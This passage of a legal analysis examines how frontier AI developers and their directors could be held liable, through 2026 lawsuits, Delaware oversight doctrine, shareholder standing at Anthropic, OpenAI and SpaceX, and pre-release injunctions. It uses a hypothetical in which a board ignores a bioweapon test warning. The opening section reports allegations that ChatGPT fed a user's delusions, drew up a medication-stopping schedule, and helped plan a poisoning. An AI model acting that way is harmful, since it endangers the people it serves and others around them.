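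OpenAI faced most of the new suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued it in October. The states filed separately but used the same outside counsel and much of the same text, and many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. In the same week, a nonprofit law group filed three suits over a 15-year-old's suicide and two adults' psychosis. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists product liability, negligence and wrongful death among their legal theories. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for stopping her medication. No court had ruled on their allegations when City News Service published *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

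Most of these plaintiffs are users or their families. The suits closest to a catastrophe come from people hurt by somebody else's use of the product, and Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several:

- The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused gunman.
- Another suit concerns a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after the chatbot had fed his delusions.
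- A North Carolina man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

A win for any of these plaintiffs would bear more directly on the pathogen case than a win for a user would. OpenAI might respond as it did in a suit over a 16-year-old's suicide, where it blamed the boy's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. A company would find it hard to argue that misuse was unforeseeable if it had tested for that misuse and found it.

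A company can end up paying billions over harm to its users before appeal courts have settled the law. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to the ABA Journal. By August, Meta had agreed to pay 47 states and several territories up to $17.1 billion over harm to young users. *How a $6M Verdict Led to Meta's $18B Settlement*, a post by Eve, which sells software to plaintiffs' law firms, credits the verdict for the settlement. Eve has a commercial interest in that explanation, and the states already had plenty of leverage because they had sued in 2023 and were in trial that August. The post also noted that chatbot makers had not yet lost a verdict and compared their position with Meta's in 2022.

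Since January 2026, California has barred developers from defending a suit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which would matter if a developer lost control of an AI system. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers death, injury and property damage, but not pure economic loss.

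### The $25 billion judgment against Meta

On October 21, 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion. The case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook users through someone else's app. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports that jurors had found 26 of 29 statements about privacy and other policies by the company and its leaders to be misleading.

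The award was so large because the jury counted each misleading statement as a separate violation for each person in its audience, which gave nearly 43.9 million violations. New Mexico law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each one, or $219.5 billion in all, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*. Judge Francis Mathew reduced that total by almost 90%.

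In the formula, this is a fine, not a payment for harm. The money goes to New Mexico's schools, and Meta's lawyer told the court that the jury had not found that any resident had seen the statements or suffered from them, according to IBTimes Australia's *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico*. By Facebook's count, the scandal may have exposed the data of 348,472 people in the state. The judgment works out to about $72,000 for each of them, probably far more than the exposure cost most of them.

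The case shows that a company's treatment of outsiders can cause it an enormous loss even when t is close to zero. It also suggests that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may understate what a frontier developer could owe. If a developer told millions of users that its model had safeguards that did not exist, a state could try to count violations in the same way under its ordinary consumer-protection law. Such a claim would require a misleading statement, so a developer that described weak safeguards honestly would be less exposed, even if its model was more harmful.

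Meta is appealing and does not have to pay in the meantime. An appeal court could well reduce the sum again, because the US Constitution limits penalties grossly out of proportion to the wrong. If the judgment stands, Meta's shareholders could sue its directors over a definite loss, as they did after an earlier $5 billion federal penalty over the same scandal.

Even a loss of this size would not threaten Meta. The company earned about $60 billion in 2025, so $25 billion is about five months' profit. An analyst quoted in Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) expected little effect on its valuation of nearly $2 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's shares fell by less than half a percent when an earlier New Mexico case brought its total bill for failing to protect children there to $942 million. Investors apparently expected few customers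 or advertisers to leave. A specialist AI developer might lose more customers, especially if banks and government agencies decided they could no longer be seen using its models.

### When the company came out ahead

Directors facing a claim for $3.1 billion might answer that the model earned the company $5 billion before the disaster. On that view, the company is $1.9 billion better off and so has lost nothing.

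Under Massey's rule, profit does not excuse a knowing breach of the law. In *McRitchie*, Laster wrote that treating a fine as just a price "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law." This rule determines whether the directors breached their duty, but a court would still have to decide whether to subtract the profit when calculating what they owe. Delaware law gives less guidance on that question.

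The American Law Institute, an influential group of lawyers, judges and scholars, takes a middle position in its *Principles of Corporate Governance*. It would let a court subtract from what directors owe any gains they can show came from the same transaction, unless that would be contrary to public policy. A shareholder could reply that public policy forbids counting profits from an illegal release. That argument would be much weaker if the release was lawful and the board had only ignored a warning.

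The directors' figure of $5 billion for the company's gain from their neglect is probably too high, because damages compare what happened with what would have happened if the directors had done their duty. Suppose an attentive board would have delayed the release by six weeks to install a filter, at a cost of $200 million in sales, and the filter would have prevented the attack. The company would have earned the rest of the $5 billion anyway. The neglect therefore gained it $200 million and cost it $3.1 billion, a net loss of $2.9 billion. The defense is far stronger if no safeguard would have worked and the only responsible choice was never to release the model, because the company would then have earned none of the $5 billion if the directors had done their duty.

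### A breach without a provable loss

Oversight failures are breaches of the duty of loyalty, and Delaware courts can order a disloyal director to pay something even if the company cannot prove a loss. The main authority is *Thorpe by Castleman v. Cerbco, Inc.* (Walsh 1996). Two brothers, George and Robert Erikson, were directors of the holding company CERBCO and controlled most of its votes. When another company asked about buying CERBCO's main subsidiary, the brothers offered to sell their own controlling shares instead, for $6 million, and didn't tell the other directors about the inquiry. The deal collapsed, but the would-be buyer had paid the brothers $75,000 to keep the talks open.

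The Delaware Supreme Court held that the brothers had been disloyal but awarded no damages for the lost sale. As shareholders, they could lawfully have voted against any sale of the subsidiary, so the sale would never have happened. But they had to hand over the $75,000 and repay what CERBCO had spent helping them negotiate.

A frontier developer's directors could try to use the first part of that ruling to argue that, if they had discussed the warning, they would have lawfully approved the release anyway and the company would have suffered the same loss. The comparison is weak because the Eriksons had a right to vote their shares selfishly, which made the outcome certain. Directors have to decide in the company's interests, and nobody can be sure what an honest discussion would have produced. Allen, the trial judge in CERBCO, had said earlier in the case that courts generally resolve uncertainty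 about damages against the wrongdoer.

The order to hand over the $75,000 is more useful to shareholders when the company's loss is hard to measure. *Duty of Loyalty* (Jenkins, 2024) describes a recent case in which BridgeStreet's directors struck a self-interested deal with a creditor. The judge found the harm to the company too speculative to calculate, but he still made two directors return their bonuses and made the directors repay what the creditor had spent on their legal protection.

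Without such a benefit, a proven breach may bring only nominal damages, a token sum that acknowledges the wrong. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld such an award against a controlling shareholder who had pressured his company into settling a legal claim for $10 million. The trial judge had found a "campaign of abuse and coercion", but had also found that the claim was worth less than the settlement, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Award Of Nominal Damages* (2025). The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) also awarded nominal damages that month in the dispute over Elon Musk's 2018 pay plan at Tesla, after reversing the trial court's decision to cancel the plan. A court can sometimes also make disloyal directors pay the other side's legal fees, according to Delaware Litigation (2012).

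Directors who ignore a safety warning seldom gain anything from it that a court could easily take back. An outside director's ordinary fee does not depend on whether the model is released on time. A court could more easily take back a chief executive's bonus if it was tied to the release date. A shareholder who proved disloyalty but no corporate loss might then recover a $20 million bonus for the company, though the families of the people killed would receive none of it.

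## Who can sue a frontier developer's board

Directors will not repay a loss or hand back a bonus unless someone sues them. The claim belongs to the company, so the families of those killed cannot bring it, and a board rarely votes to sue its own members. That leaves the shareholders, only some of whom can sue under Delaware law. Until 2026, nearly all the eligible shareholders of the specialist AI developers had good reasons not to sue.

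### Owning shares at the right time

Delaware's corporation statute requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned at least one share at the time of the wrong, or to have received it later "by operation of law", as an heir does. Courts also require the plaintiff to remain a stockholder until the case ends.

Suppose the board in the bioweapon-warning example ignores the warning on October 1, the company releases the model on November 10, and the attack comes in February. An engineer who has held shares since 2024 can sue, but an investor who bought in December cannot, even though she lost as much on each share. A former employee who owned shares in October lost the right to sue when he sold them all in January.

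The rule stops people from buying shares just to bring a lawsuit. Its defenders also argue that a late buyer paid a price that already reflected the damage. That argument is reasonable after a public scandal but makes little sense for a secret test result. Nobody outside the company knew about the warning in December, so the new investor paid full price and then bore the loss, while the former employee sold at full price and lost nothing.

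The December investor might still have a claim if the directors heard about the danger again in January and did nothing, because that would be a new failure. Courts distinguish a new failure from the lingering effects of an old one, so she could not rely only on the model still being on sale. She would also have to show that acting in January would have prevented the attack. That is plausible if the model ran on the company's own servers, where engineers could add a filter or withdraw the model. If the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run their own copy, acting in January would probably have been too late.

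Delaware courts do not let people bring derivative suits if they hold only a right to future shares, such as stock options or convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). A merger usually ends a shareholder's right to bring such a suit, as it did at Massey. If the developer goes bankrupt, a trustee may take over the claim.

### Why private developers had few plaintiffs

A private AI developer's shareholders are mostly its founders, staff and financial backers, whereas a listed company has thousands of shareholders with no other connection to it.

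Founders often run the company, so they are more likely to be defendants than plaintiffs. Employees may know more about the danger than anyone else, but they depend on the company for their jobs and often need its permission to sell their shares. Many hold options or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, so they cannot sue until those become stock.

Former employees are freer, though a developer can put pressure on them too. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company and had threatened their vested equity if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after an outcry. A former employee who wanted to sue would also have to worry about confidentiality agreements. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but does not clearly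 protect someone who gives documents to a shareholder's lawyer.

Large investors can afford a lawsuit, but they usually have better ways to protect themselves. They can call the chief executive, refuse to invest more, or sell their shares. If an investor has placed one of its partners on the board, a lawsuit against the directors might also name that partner as a defendant.

Anthropic's contracts show how many other interests such investors can have. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12% and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has committed $111 billion to Google's cloud services, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's.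 A suit that damaged Anthropic could reduce the value of these companies' shares in it and lose them a very large customer. Google has another reason not to sue, because a ruling that made directors liable for ignoring a dangerous test result would be a precedent against Alphabet's board.

OpenAI's investors had even less opportunity to sue before October 2025, because the business they had invested in was a limited liability company (LLC). Delaware lets an LLC's founding agreement remove its managers' fiduciary duties entirely. The restructuring that month turned the business into a corporation, whose charter cannot remove its directors' duty of loyalty.

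### Promises not to inspect or sue

Start-ups can make a suit even harder by asking shareholders to waive some of their rights. Agreements with employees often waive the statutory right to inspect company records. Delaware courts have not fully settled when these waivers are valid. In a 2020 case about the e-cigarette maker Juul, Laster held that a shareholder had to seek records under Delaware law, in Delaware's courts, but did not decide whether the shareholder's waiver was enforceable.

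A covenant not to sue goes further, because the shareholder promises in advance not to bring certain claims. In the leading case, *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), venture capital funds had invested in Fugue, a software company, and agreed to go along with a future sale if it met certain conditions. They had also promised not to sue over such a sale, even for breach of fiduciary duty. When the company was sold, they sued anyway, alleging that the directors had favored themselves and other insiders.

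The funds argued that nobody can validly give up the right to enforce directors' duties. Laster disagreed, because Delaware gives sophisticated investors wide freedom of contract. He required such a covenant to pass two tests:

- It must be specific, covering an identified kind of transaction rather than whatever the directors might do.
- It must be reasonable, given matters such as how clearly it was written, whether the shareholder understood it, and whether the shareholder could have refused.

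The funds' covenant not to sue met both requirements, because they were professional investors, it covered only a particular kind of sale, and they could have turned the deal down. But Laster also held that public policy bars contracts from shielding people from liability for harm they cause intentionally. The complaint supported an inference that the directors had acted in bad faith, so the covenant did not stop the suit.

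This ruling would help a shareholder with an oversight claim. A developer might ask its engineers to promise never to sue over any board decision, but that promise would be far too broad. An engineer who signed a standard form to get stock options would also have had little chance to negotiate. Oversight claims also depend on bad faith, the point at which Laster limited such promises. The directors could reply that they ignored the warning without intending to harm anyone, and the ruling does not settle whether a conscious failure to act is always intentional in the sense he meant. It probably is when the directors knew they had a duty to respond.

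Even an invalid promise can discourage people from suing, because an engineer would have to pay lawyers to prove it invalid before arguing the claim itself.

### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold about 956 million of the 980 million Class A shares offered, and existing shareholders sold the rest. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

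Anyone with about $100 could buy Anthropic stock and become a potential plaintiff. Anthropic allocated up to 20% of the offering, which could be 196 million shares, to retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). More importantly, pension funds can now own the stock. Public pension funds brought the recent suits against the boards of Boeing and eXp. Law firms that specialize in these cases often work for a share of any recovery, so a fund does not need to risk much of its own money.

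The new shareholders have little power to replace the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it gives the holder |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, among others | One vote a share and a financial interest |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | A financial interest, but normally no vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, but no financial interest |
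| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Power to elect and remove a majority of the directors, but no financial interest |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters, but no financial interest |

Anthropic warned investors that this structure might make directors hard to replace (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). But a derivative suit does not require a majority, or even a vote, so a pension fund that could never outvote the founders could still take the directors to court. This makes the right to sue more valuable at Anthropic than at a company whose shareholders can vote the board out.

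Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has a duty to balance profit against the public good. Delaware lets shareholders sue to enforce that duty only if they hold a minimum stake, which at a listed company is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An ordinary oversight claim has no minimum. Delaware's corporation statute also bars Anthropic from using its charter or bylaws to keep oversight suits out of the state's courts.

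The listing helps much less with claims about conduct before it. If the board had ignored a serious warning in September 2026, only people who already held stock then could sue over it, and the listing gives them an easy way to sell. The Paypers (*Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026) expects the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees. Those who sell all their stock could no longer challenge what the board did while Anthropic was private. The best-placed plaintiff for that period may be a former employee who sells most of their stock but keeps a few shares.

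Anthropic also warned its new investors that its models might take harmful actions and that its insurance might be insufficient, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Jarvis adds that the company mentioned "existential risks to humanity". These disclosures would make it harder for a buyer to claim that the company had hidden the danger when it sold the shares. But they do not release the directors from their duty of oversight, because investors who buy stock in a risky company are not agreeing that its board may ignore specific warnings.

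The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a shareholder and held stock before the listing, so it might be able to bring a derivative suit. But its trustees have no money at stake in the share price, and a court might doubt whether the trust could properly represent the other shareholders. No Delaware ruling appears to answer that for a trust of this kind. The trust could more easily replace a majority of the directors and let the new board decide whether to sue the old one.

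### The 3% rule at SpaceX

SpaceX, the rocket company that took over Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, went public in June. Its shareholders have much less chance of suing than Anthropic's do. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and the next year Texas passed Senate Bill 29, which lets companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the shares before they can bring a derivative suit. The law also narrowed shareholders' rights to inspect records, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026).

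SpaceX adopted the full 3% ownership threshold for suing. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* calculates that a plaintiff would need about $37 billion of stock at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* put the figure at roughly $53 billion at a later share price. Fortune (2026) concluded before the listing that probably only Musk would own enough to sue. He runs the company and controls most of its votes, so he would be an obvious defendant.

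Even if shareholders could combine their holdings to reach 3%, they would need several of the world's largest fund managers to join. Those firms seldom bring derivative suits, and each would have to explain to its clients why it was suing a company it had invested billions in.

A shareholder who met the 3% rule would still, according to Lowndes, have to use the Texas Business Court, or arbitration if that court refused the case, and waive a jury trial. SpaceX also copied demanding pleading rules from federal securities law into its bylaws, a step the firm calls novel and legally untested. Texas law protects directors of companies like SpaceX unless a plaintiff shows fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers, or a knowing violation of law. A board that forgot about a warning might have done none of these things, unless a statute such as SB 53 had required it to act.

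This means two developers could ignore the same warning about equally dangerous models and face very different legal risks. If a pathogen attack cost each company $3 billion, a pension fund with $10 million of stock could sue Anthropic's directors but not SpaceX's. This difference might lead other developers to leave Delaware. In 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's decision to move to Nevada, where directors have stronger protection, because no particular lawsuit was expected when the board decided. A frontier developer that left Delaware well before any accident could probably rely on that ruling.

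### The leading developers compared

OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. It filed for a listing in June and hoped to complete it that year, but now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that revenue fell short of the company's targets, which could make a successful listing harder. People who first invest at the listing could not sue over decisions made before it, so the longer OpenAI stays private, the more of its important decisions they will be unable to challenge in court.

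| Developer | Legal form | State of incorporation | Listed or private | Likely plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | Listed since November 2026 | Pension funds and individuals for conduct after the listing; mainly former employees for earlier conduct |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation | Delaware | Private | Former employees and perhaps a disaffected early investor |
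| SpaceX (xAI) | Ordinary corporation | Texas | Listed since June 2026 | Almost nobody, because of the 3% rule |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Listed | Pension funds and individuals |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Listed | Pension funds and individuals |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Washington | Listed | Pension funds and individuals, if Washington allows the claim |

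Alphabet and Meta have for years had many shareholders who could sue, and some have already brought derivative suits over other matters. These shareholders would find it hard to show that AI risk was central enough to a company that earns most of its money from advertising. That would be easy to show at OpenAI, but few people could bring the suit. Anthropic is now the only developer in the table that depends almost entirely on frontier models and has a large number of shareholders who can sue under Delaware law.

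Microsoft is a Washington corporation, so Washington law governs its directors' duties even if a shareholder sues elsewhere. As of *Trimm v. Kelly*, in December 2025, the state had not decided whether it recognizes oversight claims. Its judges often look to Delaware's decisions on corporate law, so they may well accept such claims eventually. Until they do, Microsoft's shareholders would first have to argue that the claim exists.

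### Getting the records

A shareholder who qualifies to sue still needs facts, and Delaware made those harder to get in March 2025. Its legislature rewrote the inspection statute so that shareholders who demand books and records can normally inspect only a fixed list of formal documents, including minutes of board and committee meetings, recent annual financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The shareholder must describe with reasonable particularity the purpose of the inspection and the records sought, which must relate specifically to that purpose.

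Shareholders normally can't inspect emails and text messages. A judge can order more records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. If the company has no minutes, the judge can order it to produce something equivalent. A developer with tidy minutes can therefore usually keep its emails private. In the eXp case, emails helped show that directors had known about allegations missing from their minutes. A shareholder of a frontier developer might now have to sue without seeing such messages.

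The list also covers materials that the board received "in connection with actions taken". In the bioweapon-warning example, the directors took no action on the test results, so the company could argue that the list excludes the testing team's slides, which are the best evidence that the board knew of the results. A court might well reject this argument, since the meeting's minutes would be open to inspection and might refer to the slides. But if the argument succeeded, a board that did nothing would be harder to investigate than one that debated the warning and made a poor decision.

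The change matters less where public documents reveal the danger. Shareholders need a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing before they can inspect company records, and a developer's published risk reports could provide one. Suppose a company reports in May that a model needs a new safeguard, then tells the state in August that someone misused the model because the safeguard was missing. A shareholder could then make a narrow demand for the minutes from May to August.

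### Why asking the board must be futile

After obtaining the documents, the shareholder still has to explain why the board should not decide whether to sue. Since a 2021 ruling about Facebook, Delaware courts have asked whether each director gained personally from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained or faces such liability. Courts treat asking the board to sue as futile if at least half of the directors meet at least one of these conditions.

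The most exposed directors at Anthropic might be those on its safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members when the company filed its prospectus were the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. A warning that reached only this committee might not be enough, because the shareholder would have to show that half of the board faced a danger of liability, or that other directors depended on someone who did.

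When deciding whether a shareholder must first ask the board to sue, courts normally consider the directors in office when the shareholder files the case, not those who ignored the warning. This could matter a great deal at Anthropic. If its board had nine members, five of them elected by the trust, the trust could replace all five after a disaster. Most of the board would then be new directors who had not ignored the warning, so a shareholder who sued the next day would probably have to ask the board first. The OpenAI Foundation could produce the same result by replacing the directors it appoints.

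A new board might be a better plaintiff than any shareholder, because it would have all the company's emails and test results and no loyalty to the old directors. But it would also have to defend the company against lawsuits by the families of those killed. If it accused the old directors of knowingly ignoring a warning, the families' lawyers could use the same accusation against the company. If, for example, a successful claim against the directors would bring in $200 million but add $1 billion to what the company paid the families, an honest board could reasonably wait until the families' suits were over, or never sue.

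## Suing before any harm has happened

A shareholder who learned that a dangerous model was about to go on sale would probably rather stop the release than recover money afterward. Delaware's Court of Chancery can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and a shareholder can ask for one on the company's behalf. The *Tooley* test, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation*, includes the question of who would benefit from "any recovery or other remedy", so it covers court orders as well as money. But no Delaware court appears to have halted a product or business operation because directors failed in their duty of oversight.

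Suing before a release has the advantage that the judge has no hindsight to set aside. After a disaster, the judge has to work out how the danger looked to the directors beforehand. The oversight duty also covers future losses, so a board can breach it before anything goes wrong. In the McDonald's sexual harassment litigation in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs relied on the principle that directors may not consciously ignore evidence that their company is suffering harm or will suffer it. However, it is much harder to get a judge to act before the harm has happened.

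### What a judge would need to see

A preliminary injunction lasts until trial. To get one in Delaware, a plaintiff must show three things:

- a reasonable probability of winning at trial
- irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money could not put right later
- a balance of hardships that favors the order

The first is difficult because winning at trial requires proving bad faith, and the shareholder would have only days or weeks, and few documents, to show that they could probably prove it.

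The second is difficult because the harm must fall on the company. In the earlier figures, a pathogen attack costs the developer $3.1 billion and a six-week delay costs it $200 million in sales. Even if the delay were certain to prevent the attack, it would be worthwhile for the company only if the chance of an attack were above about 6.5% ($200 million divided by $3.1 billion). If the judge also counted the $9 billion of harm that nobody could make the company pay for, the threshold would fall to about 1.7%. Delaying a release with a 3% chance of causing the attack would therefore be worthwhile for society as a whole but not for the company, and the shareholder sues only for the company. No judge would decide the case by this arithmetic alone, and it would not excuse an illegal release, but the directors' lawyers would still argue that the delay would cost the company more than it was worth.

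A shareholder has a stronger case for an injunction if the threatened loss would bankrupt the company or be more than the directors could ever repay, because money afterward would be a poor substitute for prevention. But courts refuse to issue injunctions against speculative harm, and it is usually hardest to show that the largest disasters are likely.

A dispute must also be ripe, meaning that the facts are settled enough for a court to decide it. In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *In re Straight Path Commc'ns Inc. Consol. S'holder Litig*, shareholders sued before a merger had closed. They claimed that the company's controller had made the company transfer assets to another of his businesses as a condition of his support. The judge found the claims unripe and put the case on hold, allowing it to be reopened once the facts matured, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation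 Blog (2017). Those shareholders wanted the merger to go ahead and did not ask for an injunction. A shareholder trying to prevent the release of an AI system could reasonably argue that waiting would defeat the purpose of the suit.

Judges may postpone a case even when a company has already lost money. A shareholder of the solar company SunPower alleged at least $8 million of damage, but part of his claim was contingent, and the Delaware Court of Chancery put the whole suit on hold because hearing it alongside a related case would be complicated and inefficient. Waiting rarely makes an oversight suit too late, because Delaware judges have treated each day of a continuing oversight failure as a separate violation when applying the deadline for suing, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart’s Officers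 and Directors* (2023). This makes it easier for a judge to make an early plaintiff wait.

Finally, Delaware law leaves the running of a company to its board. Blocking a release would require a judge to decide when the next model is ready, which awarding damages for a bad release would not. The shareholder would also usually have to post a bond to cover the company's losses if the order turned out to be wrong, and few pension funds would put up anything close to $200 million to delay a product for six weeks.

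### The injunction that Massey's shareholders did not get

Nine months after the mine explosion, while the shareholders' oversight claims were pending, Massey's board agreed to sell the company to Alpha Natural Resources, a rival with a better safety record. The claims would pass to Alpha along with everything else Massey owned, and the board had not tried to value them. The shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to block the merger because the board had not put the claims into a trust for their benefit.

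In *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, Strine (2011) thought the oversight claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but he refused the injunction. The shareholders' expert had put the loss at $900 million to $1.4 billion. Strine answered that this was what the disaster had cost Massey, and that the claims were worth far less. The shareholders would have to prove a guilty state of mind, insurance might not pay, and even the wealthy directors probably could not cover a judgment large enough to matter to a company of that size.

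He found no irreparable injury, partly because the shareholders could vote the merger down themselves and partly because a court could award money later if the merger proved tainted. The $7.1 billion merger closed the next day, according to The D&O Diary (2011). The suit was on hold for five years before the court dismissed it (Justia, *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, 2017). The shareholders had received a premium for their stock, but they recovered nothing from the directors through that suit.

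*Massey* is an imperfect guide to whether a court would stop a model release, because nobody asked Strine to close a mine. One of his reasons would not apply, since shareholders do not vote on releases. His doubts about whether the directors could pay damages might even help a shareholder argue that damages are an inadequate remedy. But he also observed that mine-safety laws exist to protect miners, not investors, and that proof of widespread law-breaking could expose Massey to larger judgments. A suit to stop a release would carry the same risk for an AI company.

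### An order to stop a known violation of law

The shareholder's best chance is to show that the release would break a statute and that the directors know it. Massey's rule against unlawful profit then prevents the directors from defending the release as a business judgment.

The Court of Chancery does stop specific wrongful acts. In 2012, it blocked Martin Marietta's hostile bid for Vulcan, a rival supplier of building materials, because Martin Marietta had broken a confidentiality agreement (The Race to the Bottom's *Delaware Courts and the "Protection" of Investors* discusses the ruling). But the two companies had agreed in that contract that a breach would cause irreparable harm. A developer makes no such agreement with its shareholders when it publishes a safety framework.

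SB 53 is the most promising statute for such a suit because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. It also covers risks from internal use, so a developer may be in violation before it releases anything, which would help with ripeness. The shareholder would need to request a precise order. A judge could enforce an order not to release a named model until its filter passes the test in the framework, but the parties would dispute what an order to comply with SB 53 required.

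Such a suit fails if the framework is vague or if the company's lawyers have advised that the release is probably legal. The judge might also hesitate because California gave its Attorney General the power to seek the Act's penalties. Even a shareholder who wins might delay the release only briefly, because the board could change the framework.

### An order to create a reporting system

A shareholder who sues before any harm has happened must show that the board has made no good-faith attempt to monitor catastrophic risk, which would be hard at any of the leading developers. Delaware's Supreme Court also held in 2014, in a case about the oil-services company C&J Energy, that a judge can order a company to take action only after a trial or on undisputed facts.

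Shareholders have usually obtained new committees and reporting rules through settlements, as at Caremark and Boeing. Massey is a more troubling example, which Strine describes in his opinion. In 2007, shareholders sued its directors in West Virginia for failing to make the company obey safety and environmental laws. A 2008 settlement required the board to form a safety and environmental committee to report to it every quarter. Federal citations for safety violations at Massey's mines had already risen every year since 2005, and they kept rising after the settlement. In 2009, regulators issued 10,653 citations and orders, a record for the company, and the explosion followed in April 2010.

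Shareholders sued before the disaster and got the committee they wanted, but 29 people still died. The record might have been even worse without the committee. But the board kept Don Blankenship as chief executive, though he had fought the regulators for years. A judge can order directors to receive reports much more easily than to act on them sensibly.

### A declaration that the directors have breached their duty

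A shareholder could ask for a declaration, which is a ruling on the parties' legal position that need not order anyone to pay or do anything. The shareholder would still have to prove bad faith, and the dispute would have to be ripe. A finding of bad faith would be valuable because the directors' exculpation clause would no longer protect them.

No court appears to have declared an oversight breach while the feared harm was still in the future. The main difficulty is that a judge would not want to rule on a failure that directors could correct before the ruling came out. Directors who ignore a warning three weeks before a release, for example, may still discuss it a few days later. The claim would be riper against a board that had gone for years without any system for hearing about dangerous capabilities, because that board would already have failed. The shareholder would still struggle to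 point to a loss.

### A records demand as a warning

Courts grant books-and-records demands far more readily than injunctions, and the shareholder does not have to prove a loss, although the 2025 limits would exclude most emails. An inspection can also support a later lawsuit. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re China Agritech, Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2013), a shareholder inspected the company's records before suing and based his complaint partly on the company's failure to produce documents it should have had. The court refused to dismiss the suit.

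A demand will not stop a release, because the company has five business days to answer before the shareholder can go to court, and a contested demand can take months. It is more immediately useful as a warning. A letter that names the failed test and is copied to every director makes it hard for any of them to claim later that nobody told them, while a letter expressing general fears about AI would do little.

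The wording of a shareholder's letter to the board also matters because, under Delaware law, a shareholder who asks the board to act can lose the right to argue that asking was futile. In a 2019 case, *Solak v. Welch*, a shareholder sent a letter with a disclaimer that it was not a formal demand, but the court treated it as one and dismissed his suit. A careful lawyer would therefore ask for documents, give the danger as the reason, and leave out any request that the directors fix it.

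### Musk v. Altman

In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk asked a federal court in Oakland, California, for much more drastic orders against the leaders of OpenAI, which he had co-founded and given $38 million in its early years. He claimed that OpenAI had breached its charitable trust, which Local News Matters described before trial as a nonprofit's duty to hold charitable assets for the purposes in its charter. He wanted $150 billion, the removal of Sam Altman from OpenAI's leadership, and the reversal of its 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

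In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case was pending, but offered an early trial. When the trial began, she told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC News). The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised to do with charitable money, which could not be determined from evidence that its models were dangerous.

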